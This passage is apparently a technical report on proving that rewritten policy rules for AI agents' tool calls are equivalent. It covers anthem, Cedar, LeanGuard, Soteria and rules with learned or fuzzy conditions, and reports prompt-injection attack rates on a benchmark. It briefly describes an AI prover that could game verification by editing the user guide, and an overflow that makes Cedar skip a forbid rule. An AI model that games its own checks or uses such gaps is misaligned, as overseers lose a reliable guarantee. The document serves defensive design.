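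When rules use arithmetic, the smallest counterexample to their equivalence can be very large. Suppose one rule never blocks anything and another blocks a request if integers x, y and z satisfy x³ + y³ + z³ = 42. Mathematicians did not know whether these rules were equivalent until 2019, when Andrew Booker and Andrew Sutherland found a solution with three 17-digit numbers. No program can decide for every polynomial equation whether it has an integer solution.

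| Method | Price | If the same rule is added to both versions |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunctive queries over given facts | Chains of fixed length only | Result survives |
| Uniform containment of Datalog without "not" | Rejects some correct rewrites | Result survives |
| Bernays–Schönfinkel formulas | No recursion, no functions, restricted quantifiers | Result survives if "not" is classical; default negation requires a check of strong equivalence |
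| Up to n objects | No claim about larger cases | No guarantee beyond n objects, and within the bound only for the kinds of addition checked |
| Induction on a particular pair | Someone has to find the proof | Result may fail, as with contains(Red, Blue) |

### Strong equivalence in anthem

The tool anthem searches for proofs that hold for any number of objects. Fandinno, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *ANTHEM 2.0*, describe the current version, which accepts a large part of the language of the solver Clingo, including whole-number arithmetic. To check strong equivalence, it works in three steps:

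1. It translates each rule into a first-order formula. For example, "q(X+1) if p(X)" becomes ∀N (p(N) → q(N+1)).
2. It makes two copies of every predicate, one for each world of here-and-there logic. With h for "here" and t for "there", the formula becomes ∀N ((hp(N) → hq(N+1)) ∧ (tp(N) → tq(N+1))). Formulas such as ∀X (hp(X) → tp(X)) link the copies, as in the SAT translation for propositional rules.
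3. It splits the claim into subproblems and sends them to Vampire, an automatic prover for first-order logic.

Vampire searches for a contradiction between the axioms and the negated claim, as the resolution check on learned Datalog rules does. *When Agda met Vampire* (2026) describes Vampire as a system that needs no help from the user but may not finish in a reasonable time.

One of Fandinno and colleagues' examples concerns a transitive relation. Read p(X) as "X is a team" and q(X, Y) as "X shares its files with Y". Both versions of the program contain F, a choice rule, which lets each pair of teams either share or not. They differ in how they make sharing transitive:

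- G₁ is a rule: if X shares with Y and Y shares with Z, then X shares with Z.
- G₂ is a constraint: reject any answer set in which X shares with Y and Y shares with Z, but X does not share with Z.

anthem has to show that F and G₁ together imply F and G₂, and the reverse. That makes four subproblems, two of which are trivial because F implies itself. The most interesting step derives G₁ from F and G₂ in the "here" world. Suppose hq(X, Y) and hq(Y, Z) hold for three teams. "Not" refers to the "there" world, so G₂ rules out that tq(X, Z) is false, and tq(X, Z) must hold. The translated choice rule requires that either hq(X, Z) holds or tq(X, Z) does not. So hq(X, Z) holds, as G₁ requires.

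The proof would fail without the choice rule, because a constraint can reject an answer set but can't support a new conclusion. Vampire solved the problem in about a tenth of a second or less. The result holds for any number of teams and any rules added later.

### External equivalence

Strong equivalence is too strict for many useful rewrites, because it also compares auxiliary predicates used only inside the program. In *External Behavior of a Logic Program and Verification of Refactoring*, Fandinno, Hansen and colleagues (2023) therefore define equivalence relative to a user guide, which lists the permitted inputs, the output predicates and any assumptions about the inputs. Two programs are externally equivalent if they give the same output for every permitted input.

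Their main example finds the primes between two numbers a and b. The first version multiplies all pairs of numbers from 2 to b, marks every product as composite, and returns each number from a to b that is not composite. A faster version requires one factor to be at most the square root of b. The user guide specifies that a and b are integers, a is greater than 1, and only "prime" is output.

For a = 10 and b = 15, both versions return 11 and 13, but their auxiliary conclusions differ. The first derives from 7 × 7 that 49 is composite, but the second doesn't because it uses only 2 and 3 as the smaller factor. If someone adds a rule that tests whether 49 is composite, the two programs can give different results. External equivalence covers new input facts that the guide permits, but not new rules that use auxiliary predicates.

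A failed proof can also expose a missing assumption. In another example from the 2023 paper, two programs define "orphan" using records of parents and living people. Given a living couple and their child, with no records of the couple's own parents, one program classifies the couple as orphans and the other classifies nobody as an orphan. The programs become provably equivalent once the user guide includes the assumption that everyone has exactly one recorded father and one recorded mother. An access rule that relies on recorded file owners could depend on the same kind of unstated assumption.

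To check external equivalence, anthem strengthens each group of "if" rules to "if and only if", a step called completion. In Hansen's example, "p if q" and "p if r" become p ↔ (q ∨ r). Completion gives the right meaning only if the program is *tight*, which means that no predicate depends positively on itself. The team policy isn't tight, and completion gets it wrong. Suppose Red and Blue list each other as members and Olga is on neither team. The completed formula still allows both teams to contain her, because "Red contains Olga" justifies "Blue contains Olga" and vice versa.

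Anthem therefore does not check the team rewrite for external equivalence. Its strong equivalence check accepts recursive rules, but the partner company's data showed that the two versions are not strongly equivalent. Neither check can verify the rewrite, even though the proof by induction takes a few lines. Users can switch off the tightness check if they have proved by hand that circular support can't arise in a particular program. Fandinno and colleagues did this for a planning problem and proved two programs equivalent for plans of any length.

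Anthem also does not accept aggregates, such as "at least two managers have approved". Fandinno and Lifschitz (2025), in *Deductive Systems for Logic Programs with Counting*, developed the theory needed to handle counting. They can prove, for instance, that if a is known to satisfy p, the number of other things that satisfy p is one less than the total. Their system proves only true equivalences but may fail to prove some of them. A second system proves them all, but it includes steps with infinitely many premises, one for each whole number, and no computer can store a proof containing such a step.

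### When the prover needs help

If Vampire fails to find a proof, the two programs may still be equivalent. A user can allow more time, look for a missing assumption, or write a proof outline with intermediate lemmas. Anthem uses a lemma only after Vampire has proved it, so a false lemma can waste time but can't lead to a false result.

Vampire could not prove within five minutes that the square-root version of the primes program is equivalent to another optimised version. It succeeded when given an outline that defines the integer square root and includes a lemma that every non-negative whole number has one. Vampire proves the lemma by induction, showing that 0 has an integer square root and that n + 1 has one if n does. The whole check then took 29 seconds on eight processor cores. The planning example also timed out without help, but took eight seconds with a single inductive lemma. Even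 simple arithmetic can be hard. Hansen reports that anthem had difficulty proving that the squares of the numbers from 0 to n are the same as the squares of those from −n to n.

AI provers are well suited to suggesting lemmas. By late 2026, AI systems could find far harder proofs than these, including OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which the company also checked in Lean, as Root.cz reported. Such systems should easily manage an induction on the length of a team chain, and a general proof assistant such as Lean would accept it because it doesn't have anthem's restrictions on recursion. The experiments with anthem don't measure how often AI-written outlines would succeed, but there is little risk in trying them because the checker verifies a proof regardless of who wrote it.

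The user guide needs more care than the proof. An AI system that is also allowed to edit the guide could make a difficult claim easy to prove by dropping an output or adding an assumption that is false in practice. Someone else should therefore decide what the two programs must agree on.

Better provers can't remove undecidability, because an AI prover is a program. If it could supply either a checkable proof of equivalence or a counterexample for every pair of Datalog rule sets, running it would decide equivalence, which Shmueli proved impossible. Counterexamples in Datalog are finite databases, so a program that tries all of them will eventually find one if it exists. If a reliable proof system had a checkable proof of every true equivalence, a second program could find those proofs by trying all possible ones. Running both searches would then decide equivalence, so every reliable proof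 system with checkable proofs must lack proofs for some equivalent pairs.

An administrator can still require a checked proof for every rewrite and reject any rewrite that isn't proved within a time limit. Because of undecidability, this policy rejects some correct rewrites, but it never accepts an incorrect one. A learner whose rewrite is rejected can try a smaller change, or leave the recursive rules unchanged and simplify only the rules around them.

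## Two policy languages built for checking: Cedar and LeanGuard

No program can compare every pair of recursive rule sets, so a rule language's designers must give up either some expressiveness or the guarantee of automatic comparison. Cedar, the language behind AWS's gate, leaves out recursion and quantifiers so that a solver can compare any two rule sets. LeanGuard, a gate for AI agents published in November 2026, uses a far more expressive language. Its rules are programs in the proof assistant Lean and can refer to earlier events, but comparing two versions of them may require someone to find a proof.

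### What Cedar's rules can express

A Cedar rule either permits or forbids requests. It can limit who is asking, what they want to do and to which resource, and it can add further conditions. Cedar allows a request if at least one permit rule matches it and no forbid rule does. The main example in *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) is a to-do application. One permit rule lets users read a list if they belong to its team of readers or editors, and one forbid rule stops interns from creating lists.

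Teams can contain other teams to any depth, but Cedar doesn't need a recursive rule for this. An ordinary program first finds each user's *ancestors*, which are all the teams that contain the user directly or through other teams. The application supplies this complete set, and the rule only tests whether the readers' team is in it.

The restriction limits what rules can express. A Cedar rule can't search through all teams for one that contains both an agent and a file's owner, so the application would have to do that search and store the result as an attribute. Rego, a widely used policy language based on Datalog, allows such searches within its rules. Cutler and colleagues expect an analysis tool for Rego to be difficult to build because equivalence of Datalog programs is undecidable.

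### A translation without quantifiers

Each application has a schema, which lists its types of object, their attributes and the possible actions. Cedar's compiler uses the schema to translate rules into formulas for an SMT solver, with a separate query for each action and each combination of types. For reading a list, the solver can choose any user, any list, and any functions that give the attributes and ancestors of objects. The condition that the user belongs to the readers' team becomes:

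readers(list) ∈ ancestors(user)

Because these functions cover unlimited numbers of users and teams, a single query applies to organisations of every size.

However, the solver might also choose ancestors that no real hierarchy could have. Suppose a rule requires team A to be inside team B and team B to be inside team A. This can never happen, but the solver could set ancestors(A) = {B} and ancestors(B) = {A} and report a false counterexample. Two conditions exclude such cases:

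- No object is its own ancestor.
- If u is an ancestor of t, then every ancestor of u is also an ancestor of t.

Stating these conditions for all objects would require a universal quantifier ("for every"), which would make the problem undecidable. The compiler therefore states them only for the *footprint*, the finite set of objects that the rules refer to, such as the user, the list and the list's readers. In the example, the footprint is A and B. The second condition requires ancestors(B) ⊆ ancestors(A). The solver's choice violates this because {A} is not a subset of {B}.

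Ignoring all the other objects is safe because any counterexample that satisfies the conditions on the footprint can be turned into a real one. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) does this by giving every object outside the footprint an empty set of ancestors. The rules never use those sets, so no decision changes. The two conditions then hold for every object, because an object without ancestors can't be its own ancestor and has none to pass on to the objects below it. In one of Torlak's examples, the solver had made the course category "All" its own ancestor, and the repair removed this loop without affecting the counterexample.

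### The equivalence theorem and its proof in Lean

Let D be the formula that is true when two rules disagree, and let W be the conditions on the footprint. Cutler and colleagues state the following theorem:

W ∧ D is unsatisfiable ⇔ the rules agree on every well-formed input that fits the schema

The left-to-right direction of this equivalence is soundness, which means that if the solver finds no counterexample, none exists. The right-to-left direction is completeness, which means that if the rules agree everywhere, the solver won't report a false counterexample.

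In 2024 the proof existed only on paper, though work on a Lean version had begun. Torlak has since finished the Lean version, which covers whole rule sets and all the features of Cedar 4.4. It includes proofs about the compiler, the way permits and forbids combine, the footprint conditions, and the program that produces counterexamples. According to Torlak, nobody could prove completeness earlier because the solver's answer describes infinitely many objects, and nobody had a method for turning it into a finite input for Cedar.

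The proofs took about 500 hours and fill 21,747 lines, but they make new kinds of checks quick to add. Once they existed, Torlak needed one working day to write five analyses, including equivalence and inclusion, and prove them sound and complete.

The theorem still assumes that the solver is correct and that the data is complete, meaning that every object mentioned in the rules, the request or another object's record has its own record. AWS runs a version written in Rust, which it tests daily against the Lean version.

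### How an equivalence result can expire

To measure how long the check takes, Cutler and colleagues rewrote the rules of three applications modelled on GitHub, Google Drive and a to-do list. In the GitHub example, one rule lets a repository's writers perform the action "write", and an otherwise identical rule lets them perform "triage". A single rule for any action in the list [write, triage] can replace both. The solver confirmed that this kind of change was correct in all three applications. Each time in the table is the sum of the median translation time and the median solving time over 50 runs.

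| Version | GitHub | Google Drive | To-do list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 61 ms | 45 ms | 120 ms |
| Incorrect | 71 ms | 55 ms | 134 ms |

The "incorrect" version came from a change to the schema, with no further change to the rules. In the GitHub example, the researchers added a new action as a *child* of "write". Cedar's `==` matches only the named action, while `in` also matches its children. As long as no action had children, the two tests gave the same result. With the new schema, the merged rule lets writers perform the new action, and the original pair does not. If the new action were "erase the repository's history", the rewrite would have given every writer a dangerous permission. (The incorrect version takes slightly longer because the extra action needs an extra query.)

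The theorem is still correct, since it covers only inputs that fit the schema. The schema should be recorded with the proof, like the assumptions used earlier to simplify propositional rules, and changing it requires a new check. Each check takes about a tenth of a second, so there is little reason not to automate it.

This is particularly relevant to AI agents because AWS generates the schema for its gate from the descriptions of the agent's tools. Connecting a new tool changes the schema even if nobody edits a rule, and an earlier equivalence result does not cover the new tool's actions.

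### Cedar as a gate for AI agents

AWS analyses an agent's rules when someone writes them and again when an administrator attaches them to the gate. The second analysis covers the whole rule set, so it can catch conflicts between rules. For example, one rule might permit refunds under $100 for Gold customers while another forbids refunds under $500 for Gold and Platinum customers. Each looks reasonable alone, but the first can never take effect. If the analysis finds such a conflict, AWS rejects the change and explains the problem to the author.

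The gate also identifies the tools that the rules would always deny and removes them from the agent's list. The agent then can't waste time on calls that have no chance of succeeding, and an attacker can't get it to try a tool that isn't on the list.

These analyses look for rules that are suspicious whatever their author intended. AutoCedar, which Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026), in *AUTOCEDAR*, presented in July 2026, checks rules against requirements specific to the application. It works in four steps:

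1. A language model divides a requirements document into small conditions, each linked to a sentence. A reviewer, either a person or another model, approves or rejects them.
2. An ordinary program combines the approved conditions into *floors* and *ceilings*. The rules must allow everything in a floor and nothing outside a ceiling.
3. The model writes the rules, and Cedar's compiler checks both inclusions.
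4. If a check fails, the model receives a counterexample, if there is one, and is told whether to tighten or loosen the rules. By default it has 20 attempts.

In one example, band members and the producer may download an album's tracks, but nobody may download a track under embargo. When the researchers deleted the embargo rule by hand, the compiler returned a request by the producer to download an embargoed track.

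With both models tested, AutoCedar found satisfactory rules for all 221 tasks in a benchmark that supplied the floors and ceilings, and it needed fewer than three attempts on average. In an experiment on 100 of these tasks, the model solved 85 in a single attempt without seeing the targets, 94 when given the verifier's raw error messages, and all 100 when given AutoCedar's more specific feedback.

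Another test gives better evidence of whether the rules match what people want. Vatsa and colleagues compared the rules generated from 200 written requirements with hidden reference rules. AutoCedar's rules were equivalent to the reference in 178 cases, compared with 132 when the same model wrote the rules directly. All 197 runs that finished met their own floors and ceilings, but 19 disagreed with the reference. In all 19, the floors or ceilings were wrong, most often because a floor required the rules to allow something that the reference denied.

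The solver worked correctly in these cases, and the errors arose before it ran. Joining the floors produces a rule set that passes any target AutoCedar computes, so the model's search matters only when the target comes from elsewhere. The important step is the reviewer's approval of the conditions, but Vatsa and colleagues have not yet evaluated the system with human reviewers.

AutoCedar also doesn't check actions that are missing from the requirements. Cedar blocks these by default, but if the model wrote a permit for one of them, no floor or ceiling would detect it. Adding a ceiling that allows nothing for each of these actions would fix this.

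### Rules about earlier events

Many safety rules depend on what the agent has already done. An agent might have to read an order before changing it, for instance, or obtain approval before making a payment. Cedar can check such a rule only if the application records the history and supplies it as data. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, instead give the rules three operators for referring to past events:

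- **previous p** means that p held at the preceding relevant event.
- **once p** means that p held at some event in the history.
- **p since q** means that q held at some event and p has held at every event after it.

A rule can then require "once (the agent read this order)" before a change, or limit an order to one change with "not once (the agent changed this order)". If a manager can withdraw approval, the rule would be "(no withdrawal) since approval". This stops holding when the manager withdraws approval and holds again if the manager gives new approval.

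Each operator can have a time limit, such as ten minutes, and can be restricted to events that concern the same user, conversation or object. Restricting it to the same object matters in the first example, because otherwise reading order 11 would allow the agent to change order 12.

LeanGuard has permits, forbids and *requirements*, which are conditions that a call must satisfy in addition to having a permit. For a proposed call c, with its history and the relevant data, the decision is:

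allow(c) ⇔ (some permit holds) ∧ (every requirement holds) ∧ (no forbid holds) ∧ (no rule fails to evaluate)

In LeanGuard, only the rules that apply to a call affect the decision. An added permit can't override an unmet requirement, just as it can't override a forbid in Cedar.

### Proving that the gate follows its rules

The program that evaluates the three operators could contain errors, so Sankar and colleagues also defined the operators' meaning independently, using LeanLTL, a Lean library for linear temporal logic. This logic normally describes the future, with operators such as "next", "finally" and "until". To apply it to the past, they read the history from the newest event to the oldest, so "previous" becomes "next", "once" becomes "finally" and "since" becomes "until".

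They proved in Lean that, for every formula and every history, the program returns true exactly when the history satisfies the formula under this definition. They then extended the proof to the complete decision, including the condition about failed rules. Lean checks the proofs when someone builds the policy, so the gate doesn't have to construct a proof for each call.

The theorem guarantees that LeanGuard correctly applies whatever policy it receives, provided that the data are accurate and every important call passes through the gate. The theorem doesn't compare policies. If a learner rewrites a rule, LeanGuard will apply the new version as correctly as the old one, even if the two versions produce different decisions.

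### Comparing rules about the past

It is easy to make a mistake when simplifying such rules. Suppose a payment requires this condition:

once (a manager gave approval ∧ the event concerned invoice 12)

Someone splits it into two simpler conditions:

once (a manager gave approval) ∧ once (the event concerned invoice 12)

If a manager approves invoice 11 and the agent then opens invoice 12, the second version allows the payment and the first does not. The first requires both conditions to hold at the same event. (With "or" in place of "and", the split would be correct.)

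A program can always decide whether two formulas in plain linear temporal logic are equivalent, but the problem is PSPACE-complete. Prasad Sistla and Edmund Clarke showed this in 1985 for infinite sequences of events, and Giuseppe De Giacomo and Moshe Vardi showed it in 2013 for finite ones. PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve with memory polynomial in the length of the input, with no limit on time. It includes all of NP and coNP, so comparing temporal rules is at least as hard as comparing propositional rules, and researchers generally believe it is harder.

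This is difficult partly because the shortest counterexample can be extremely long. Twenty atoms can serve as the digits of a binary counter, and a fairly short formula can require the counter to start at zero and increase by one at each event. If two rules disagree only when all 20 digits are 1, the shortest history that reveals this has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 events. Tests on ordinary logs would almost certainly miss the disagreement. Real safety rules are usually much simpler, so this worst case may rarely matter.

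Sankar and colleagues note that LeanGuard's language extends plain temporal logic with time limits and groups of related events. Its atoms can be any conditions programmed in Lean, so no program can decide equivalence for every pair of policies. One can still state the equivalence of two particular versions as a Lean theorem and look for a proof, a suitable task for an AI prover. The researchers kept each policy fixed during their experiments, so they had no rewrites to compare.

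After a denial, a Lean program can search for a small change to the call that preserves the user's intent, such as sending a refund to the original payment method, and automatically prove that the policy would allow the changed call. In a replay of recorded denials, the program found a proven repair for 88 of the 252 denials caused by the values of a call's arguments, in a median time of 2 milliseconds. The gate doesn't yet use these repairs while an agent is working.

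### LeanGuard's results

Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard with five Qwen models on two benchmarks. τ²-bench contains customer-service tasks for a shop, an airline and a telephone company, and the researchers wrote 45 rules for these tasks. DTap tests whether agents resist malicious instructions given directly or hidden in the data they read. When LeanGuard denied a call in these runs, the agent received the broken rule and a hint about how to satisfy it.

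| Measure | No gate | LeanGuard |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench: tasks completed | 72.7% | 70.9% |
| DTap: harmless tasks completed | 53.1% | 12.5% |
| DTap: direct attacks that succeeded | 57.9% | 5.9% |
| DTap: indirect attacks that succeeded | 22.3% | 3.8% |

On τ²-bench, agents without a gate carried out at least 33 calls that broke the rules and changed something. With LeanGuard they carried out none, as the design guarantees, and the small drop in completed tasks was not statistically significant. When the gate denied calls without explaining why, completion fell to 68.9%, a statistically significant drop.

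Progent, which judges each call separately, did not help on this measure. At least 2.6% of its episodes contained a call that broke LeanGuard's rules, compared with 2.0% without a gate, though this difference could easily be chance. Many violations were actions taken in the wrong order, such as acting on a phone line before identifying the customer. The comparison isn't neutral, since LeanGuard's own rules define a violation, but it shows how much a gate can miss if it ignores history.

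The DTap results overstate the protection that a more useful policy would provide, because an agent that can't book flights can't be tricked into booking one. The researchers gave agents permission to read records but not to change anything, and the simulated users could not grant more. Agents therefore failed every harmless task in travel, finance and law. In the medical tasks, LeanGuard denied the registration of patients. Even with those tasks excluded, completion of harmless tasks fell from 60.2% to 24.3%.

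The telephone-company tasks are a fairer test because they rarely require changes. Agents completed about 75% of the harmless tasks with or without LeanGuard, and LeanGuard reduced the success rate of direct attacks from 55.1% to 2.4%.

Across DTap, 289 attacks succeeded despite LeanGuard. During these attacks, the gate never allowed a call that changed anything. The harm was in what the agent wrote to the user, such as a wrong bill amount or a manipulated diagnosis, which a gate on tool calls can't prevent.

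### Checking a plan before it starts

A gate that checks only past events can stop an action that comes too early, but it can't guarantee that a required later step will happen. For example, if an agent must read back every file it writes, the gate can't determine at the time of a write request whether the agent will later read the file.

In Soteria (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), the agent first writes a plan with all its branches. Before any tool runs, the program verifier Dafny checks that every call satisfies the tool's stated preconditions, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every path through it obeys the policy. In one example, a plan cancels an airline reservation without checking whether the passenger has already flown. Dafny rejects it before the reservation is cancelled, and the agent can correct the plan.

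This proof applies only to the plan, and the language model that carries it out may deviate from it. Some plans also fail verification in all eight attempts allowed. Soteria therefore checks each call during execution as well. With GPT-5.4-mini on the airline tasks, adding verification to the planner raised the share of tasks without a violation from 74% to 80%, and the full system with runtime checks reached 100%. So the runtime checks, more than the verified plans, explain why He and colleagues found no violations in 207 tasks.

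The plans seem to help agents finish their work. With Claude Opus 4.6, Soteria completed 88% of the airline tasks without a violation, compared with 56% for the best alternative.

### When a rule fails to evaluate

Sometimes a gate can't determine whether a rule matches, for example because a record is missing or a calculation fails. Cedar ignores such a rule, even if it is a forbid, and reports the error separately. Its documentation calls this "skip on error". LeanGuard denies the action instead. The table shows the difference, assuming no other rule matches.

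| Situation | Cedar | LeanGuard |
|---|---|---|
| The only permit fails | Denies | Denies |
| One permit fails, another matches | Allows | Denies |
| A permit matches, a forbid fails | **Allows** | Denies |

The last row is the dangerous one. Suppose a shop lets its agent place orders but forbids any order whose quantity, added to the number of items already reserved, exceeds 1,000. Cedar's largest whole number is 9,223,372,036,854,775,807. If the agent orders that many and one item is already reserved, the sum is too large to represent, so evaluating the forbid rule causes an error. Cedar then ignores the rule and allows the order, although it would have blocked an order for 1,001. Checking the rule against the schema doesn't reveal the problem, because both values have the right type.

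It is safer to keep the limit in the forbid and make sure the forbid can't fail than to move the limit into the permit. The forbid can first test whether either number is negative or above 1,000. If one of these conditions is true, Cedar stops evaluating and never reaches the addition. A solver can then confirm that no request causes an error, and AutoCedar includes this check for every kind of request in its targets. With a permit such as "permit an order if the total is at most 1,000", an overflow would make the permit fail and Cedar would deny the order, but the limit would not apply to permits that someone adds later.

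Cedar's equivalence check accounts for errors. It would find that "permit unless the total exceeds 1,000" is not equivalent to a general permit combined with a rule forbidding totals above 1,000, since the two differ exactly when the addition overflows. But it can't detect problems caused by records that the application fails to supply, because the equivalence theorem assumes complete data. For example, if a rule forbids payments from accounts whose owner is suspended and the owner's record is missing, evaluating the rule causes an error, so Cedar ignores the rule.

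LeanGuard's approach prevents these failures and a related one involving "not". If a rule requires that an order is *not* under investigation, a gate that treats missing information as "false" would let through an order whose investigation status is missing. LeanGuard treats the missing status as an error and denies the action.

However, LeanGuard can block harmless work for technical reasons. On τ²-bench, it stopped 1,702 calls, 72 of them because of faults in the software that connected it to the benchmark. On DTap, it stopped 5,792 calls because it could not determine what they would do, and almost half of these were general shell commands. A faulty permit can also block calls that another permit allows, so a learner that adds a faulty permit may take permissions away from the agent. In Cedar, that permit would have no effect.

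## Rules whose conditions are judged by a neural network

Many rules need neural networks because nobody can write an exact program for a condition such as "the message contains medical advice". An atom whose truth value comes from a trained model is called a learned atom. A missing record or an overflowing sum produces an error that a gate can respond to, but a neural network rarely produces one when its answer is unreliable. If a gate asks whether a file is temporary, the network returns an answer even when that answer is little better than a guess.

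Equivalence proofs still hold when the atoms are learned. The solver treated d, t and s as uninterpreted symbols, so its proof that the original rules F and the merged rule G agree in all eight cases applies whatever the classifiers return, even when they are wrong.

Proofs of inclusion and proofs of invariants carry over in the same way, but the meaning of the invariant proofs changes. The invariant "Every destructive action in a system path is blocked" now covers only the actions that the classifiers label as destructive and in a system path.

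This holds only if the proof did not assume that some combinations of atom values never occur, the network gives both rule sets the same answers, and each answer is strictly true or false. These conditions were easy to take for granted when small programs computed the atoms.

### An assumption that the files satisfy and the classifier violates

The shorter rule H, "block if destructive and not temporary", is equivalent to F only if no file is both temporary and in a system path. Suppose this is true of every file on the machine, and the agent tries to delete a system library called `libcache.so`. The path check correctly reports a system path, but a classifier wrongly labels the file as temporary because of its name. F blocks the deletion through Rule 2, but H allows it.

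If the classifier makes this mistake for 2% of system files, and the other two atoms are always right, H lets through 2% of the attempts to delete system files, while F lets through none. Rule 2, which seemed unnecessary because it covered a case that never happens, also protected the system against errors in another atom.

Using a single classifier to choose one label from "temporary", "system file" and "neither" would make the assumption true of the outputs and restore the equivalence between F and H. But if the classifier chose "temporary" for the library, both would allow the deletion, so F would become as unsafe as H.

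### Two answers to the same question

Both rules in F use t. Suppose the gate queries a language model separately for each rule, and the agent proposes a destructive action in a system path. If the model returns "temporary" for Rule 1 and "not temporary" for Rule 2, neither rule matches and the gate allows the action. F would have blocked it if the model had returned the same answer both times. The merged rule G blocks it whichever answer the model returns, because G needs only one of "not temporary" and "in a system path" to be true, and the action is in a system path.

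Language models can change their answers when given the same input again. In *SCOPE*, Mazza and Levi (2026) ran several models five times on the task of working out which items on a screen a user is referring to. Given the whole policy, GPT-5.5 changed its answer at least once on 37% of the examples, and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 26%. Mazza and Levi's own system splits a policy into narrow questions, which a cheaper model answers, and combines the answers with Python code. With two open-weight models, 5% to 7% of its results changed, and it was slightly more accurate than the larger models. The cheaper models also ran with reasoning turned off, so it isn't clear how much of the stability came from the narrow questions.

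Rewriting the rules can also change the question put to the neural network. Some guardrail models (models that screen an AI system's inputs or outputs) read the full list of rules before giving a verdict. *LPG* (2026) reports that the accuracy of one such model, DynaGuard, shifted by up to 7.4 percentage points when only the order of the rules changed. A shift that large means at least 7.4% of the verdicts changed, even though the order of such rules makes no logical difference.

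The gate can solve both problems simply by querying the model once per action for each atom, using a fixed question that doesn't include the rules, and storing the answer for every rule that needs it. Anyone who tests two versions of a rule set on old logs should also reuse the stored answers, or some of the differences between their results will be noise from the model.

### Truth values between 0 and 1

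Many classifiers return a score such as 0.6. The gate can round each score, treating anything above 0.5 as true, and then apply the rules as usual. The equivalence proof still holds, but the gate treats scores of 0.51 and 0.99 alike. To use the difference between such scores, some systems calculate a score for the whole rule and round only at the end.

Fuzzy logic does this one connective at a time. As the survey *From Statistical Relational to Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2021) explains, a program parses the formula into a tree and works upwards from the atoms, replacing each connective with an arithmetic operation. In product fuzzy logic, these are:

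- x and y = xy
- x or y = x + y − xy
- not x = 1 − x

Suppose a neural network gives condition p a score of 0.6, and "and" is computed by multiplying scores. Then "p and p" scores 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. With a threshold of 0.5, "block if p" blocks the action but "block if p and p" allows it, though the two rules are logically equivalent.

F and G have the same problem as "p and p". Suppose the action is certainly destructive (d = 1), the file is probably temporary (t = 0.6) and it is probably not in a system path (s = 0.2). Rule 1 scores 0.4 and Rule 2 scores 0.12, so F scores 0.4 + 0.12 − 0.048 = 0.472 and the gate allows the action, but G scores 0.4 + 0.2 − 0.08 = 0.52 and the gate blocks it.

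The error in F comes from the 0.048 that product logic subtracts to avoid counting the overlap between the two rules twice. The rules don't overlap, because Rule 1 requires a file that is not temporary and Rule 2 requires a temporary one.

The table compares product logic with two other fuzzy logics and with exact probability, using the same scores. Łukasiewicz logic uses max(0, x + y − 1) for "and" and min(1, x + y) for "or". Gödel logic uses min(x, y) for "and" and max(x, y) for "or". "Not" is 1 − x throughout.

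| Method | p and p | p or not p | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.36 | 0.76 | 0.472 | 0.52 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0.2 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Gödel | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Exact probability | 0.6 | 1 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

In Gödel logic with a threshold of 0.5, if no score is exactly 0.5, rounding the final score gives the same decision as rounding each atom first, so equivalent rules give the same decision. This is because the minimum of two scores is above 0.5 only if both are, the maximum is above 0.5 only if at least one is, and 1 − x is above 0.5 only if x is below it. At other thresholds, equivalent rules can give different decisions. For example, with p = 0.6 and a threshold of 0.7, "p or not p" scores 0.6 and counts as false, although it is always true in classical logic.

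### Why training favours the wrong kind of "and"

Developers also use these logics to train networks to satisfy a rule, but Gödel's minimum works poorly for this. If one condition scores 0.2 and another 0.5, raising the second to 0.9 leaves the minimum at 0.2, so training doesn't reward the improvement. Researchers want a conjunction whose score rises whenever either part improves, a property called shadow-lifting.

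*A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) formalises several of these logics in the proof assistant Rocq. It cites Varnai and Dimarogonas's result that no conjunction can combine shadow-lifting with two ordinary laws of logic: "p and p" equals p, and regrouping a chain of "and"s does not change its value.

A smooth conjunction cannot be both associative and idempotent if its score always rises with the score of each part. Let f(q) be the score of "p and q" for a fixed p. By associativity, "p and (p and q)" equals "(p and p) and q", which equals "p and q" by idempotence. So f(f(q)) = f(q), and f leaves every score it produces unchanged. If f rises with q near p, its slope there must therefore be 1. The same holds for the other part of the conjunction, so raising both parts by 0.01 would raise the score by about 0.02. But since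 "p and p" equals p, the score should rise by only 0.01.

Every logic built for this kind of training must therefore violate one of the two laws, so some harmless-looking rewrite will change its scores. Product logic violates the first. According to *Logic of Differentiable Logics* (2023), a logic called STL violates the second, so moving brackets can change a score.

### Why exact probability is safe under rewriting

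Computing the exact probability avoids this defect because it means adding up the probabilities of all the cases in which the formula is true, instead of combining values at each connective. Equivalent formulas are true in the same cases, so they get the same total. For example, "p and p" is true only when p is true, so its probability is that of p, 0.6.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, built a training penalty on this principle. For a formula α and atom probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, the semantic loss is, up to a constant factor,

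−log Σ (over cases x that satisfy α) Π (xᵢ true) pᵢ · Π (xᵢ false) (1 − pᵢ)

Xu and colleagues prove that equivalent formulas always have the same loss. They derive this from a requirement that a stricter formula never has a lower loss than a looser one. Similarly, if the new rules block every case that the old ones blocked, their probability of blocking is at least as high, so at any fixed threshold they block whenever the old ones did.

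In their experiments, they expressed "exactly one of these labels is correct" in fuzzy logic in two reasonable ways. One version scored 1 whatever the network's output, so the network could learn nothing from it. The other stayed within 0.01 of 1 and was no more useful.

Exact probability can take a lot of computation because the number of terms in the sum can double with each added atom. *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* (2025) gives this combinatorial explosion as the reason that fuzzy logic takes less computation. Programs usually avoid listing the cases by first compiling the formula into a circuit in which the branches of every "or" exclude each other and the parts of every "and" share no atoms. Replacing "or" with addition and "and" with multiplication then gives the correct probability. F already has this form, so its probability is 0.4 + 0.12 = 0.52. Compiling can be very slow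 for some formulas, but a rule set has to be compiled only once.

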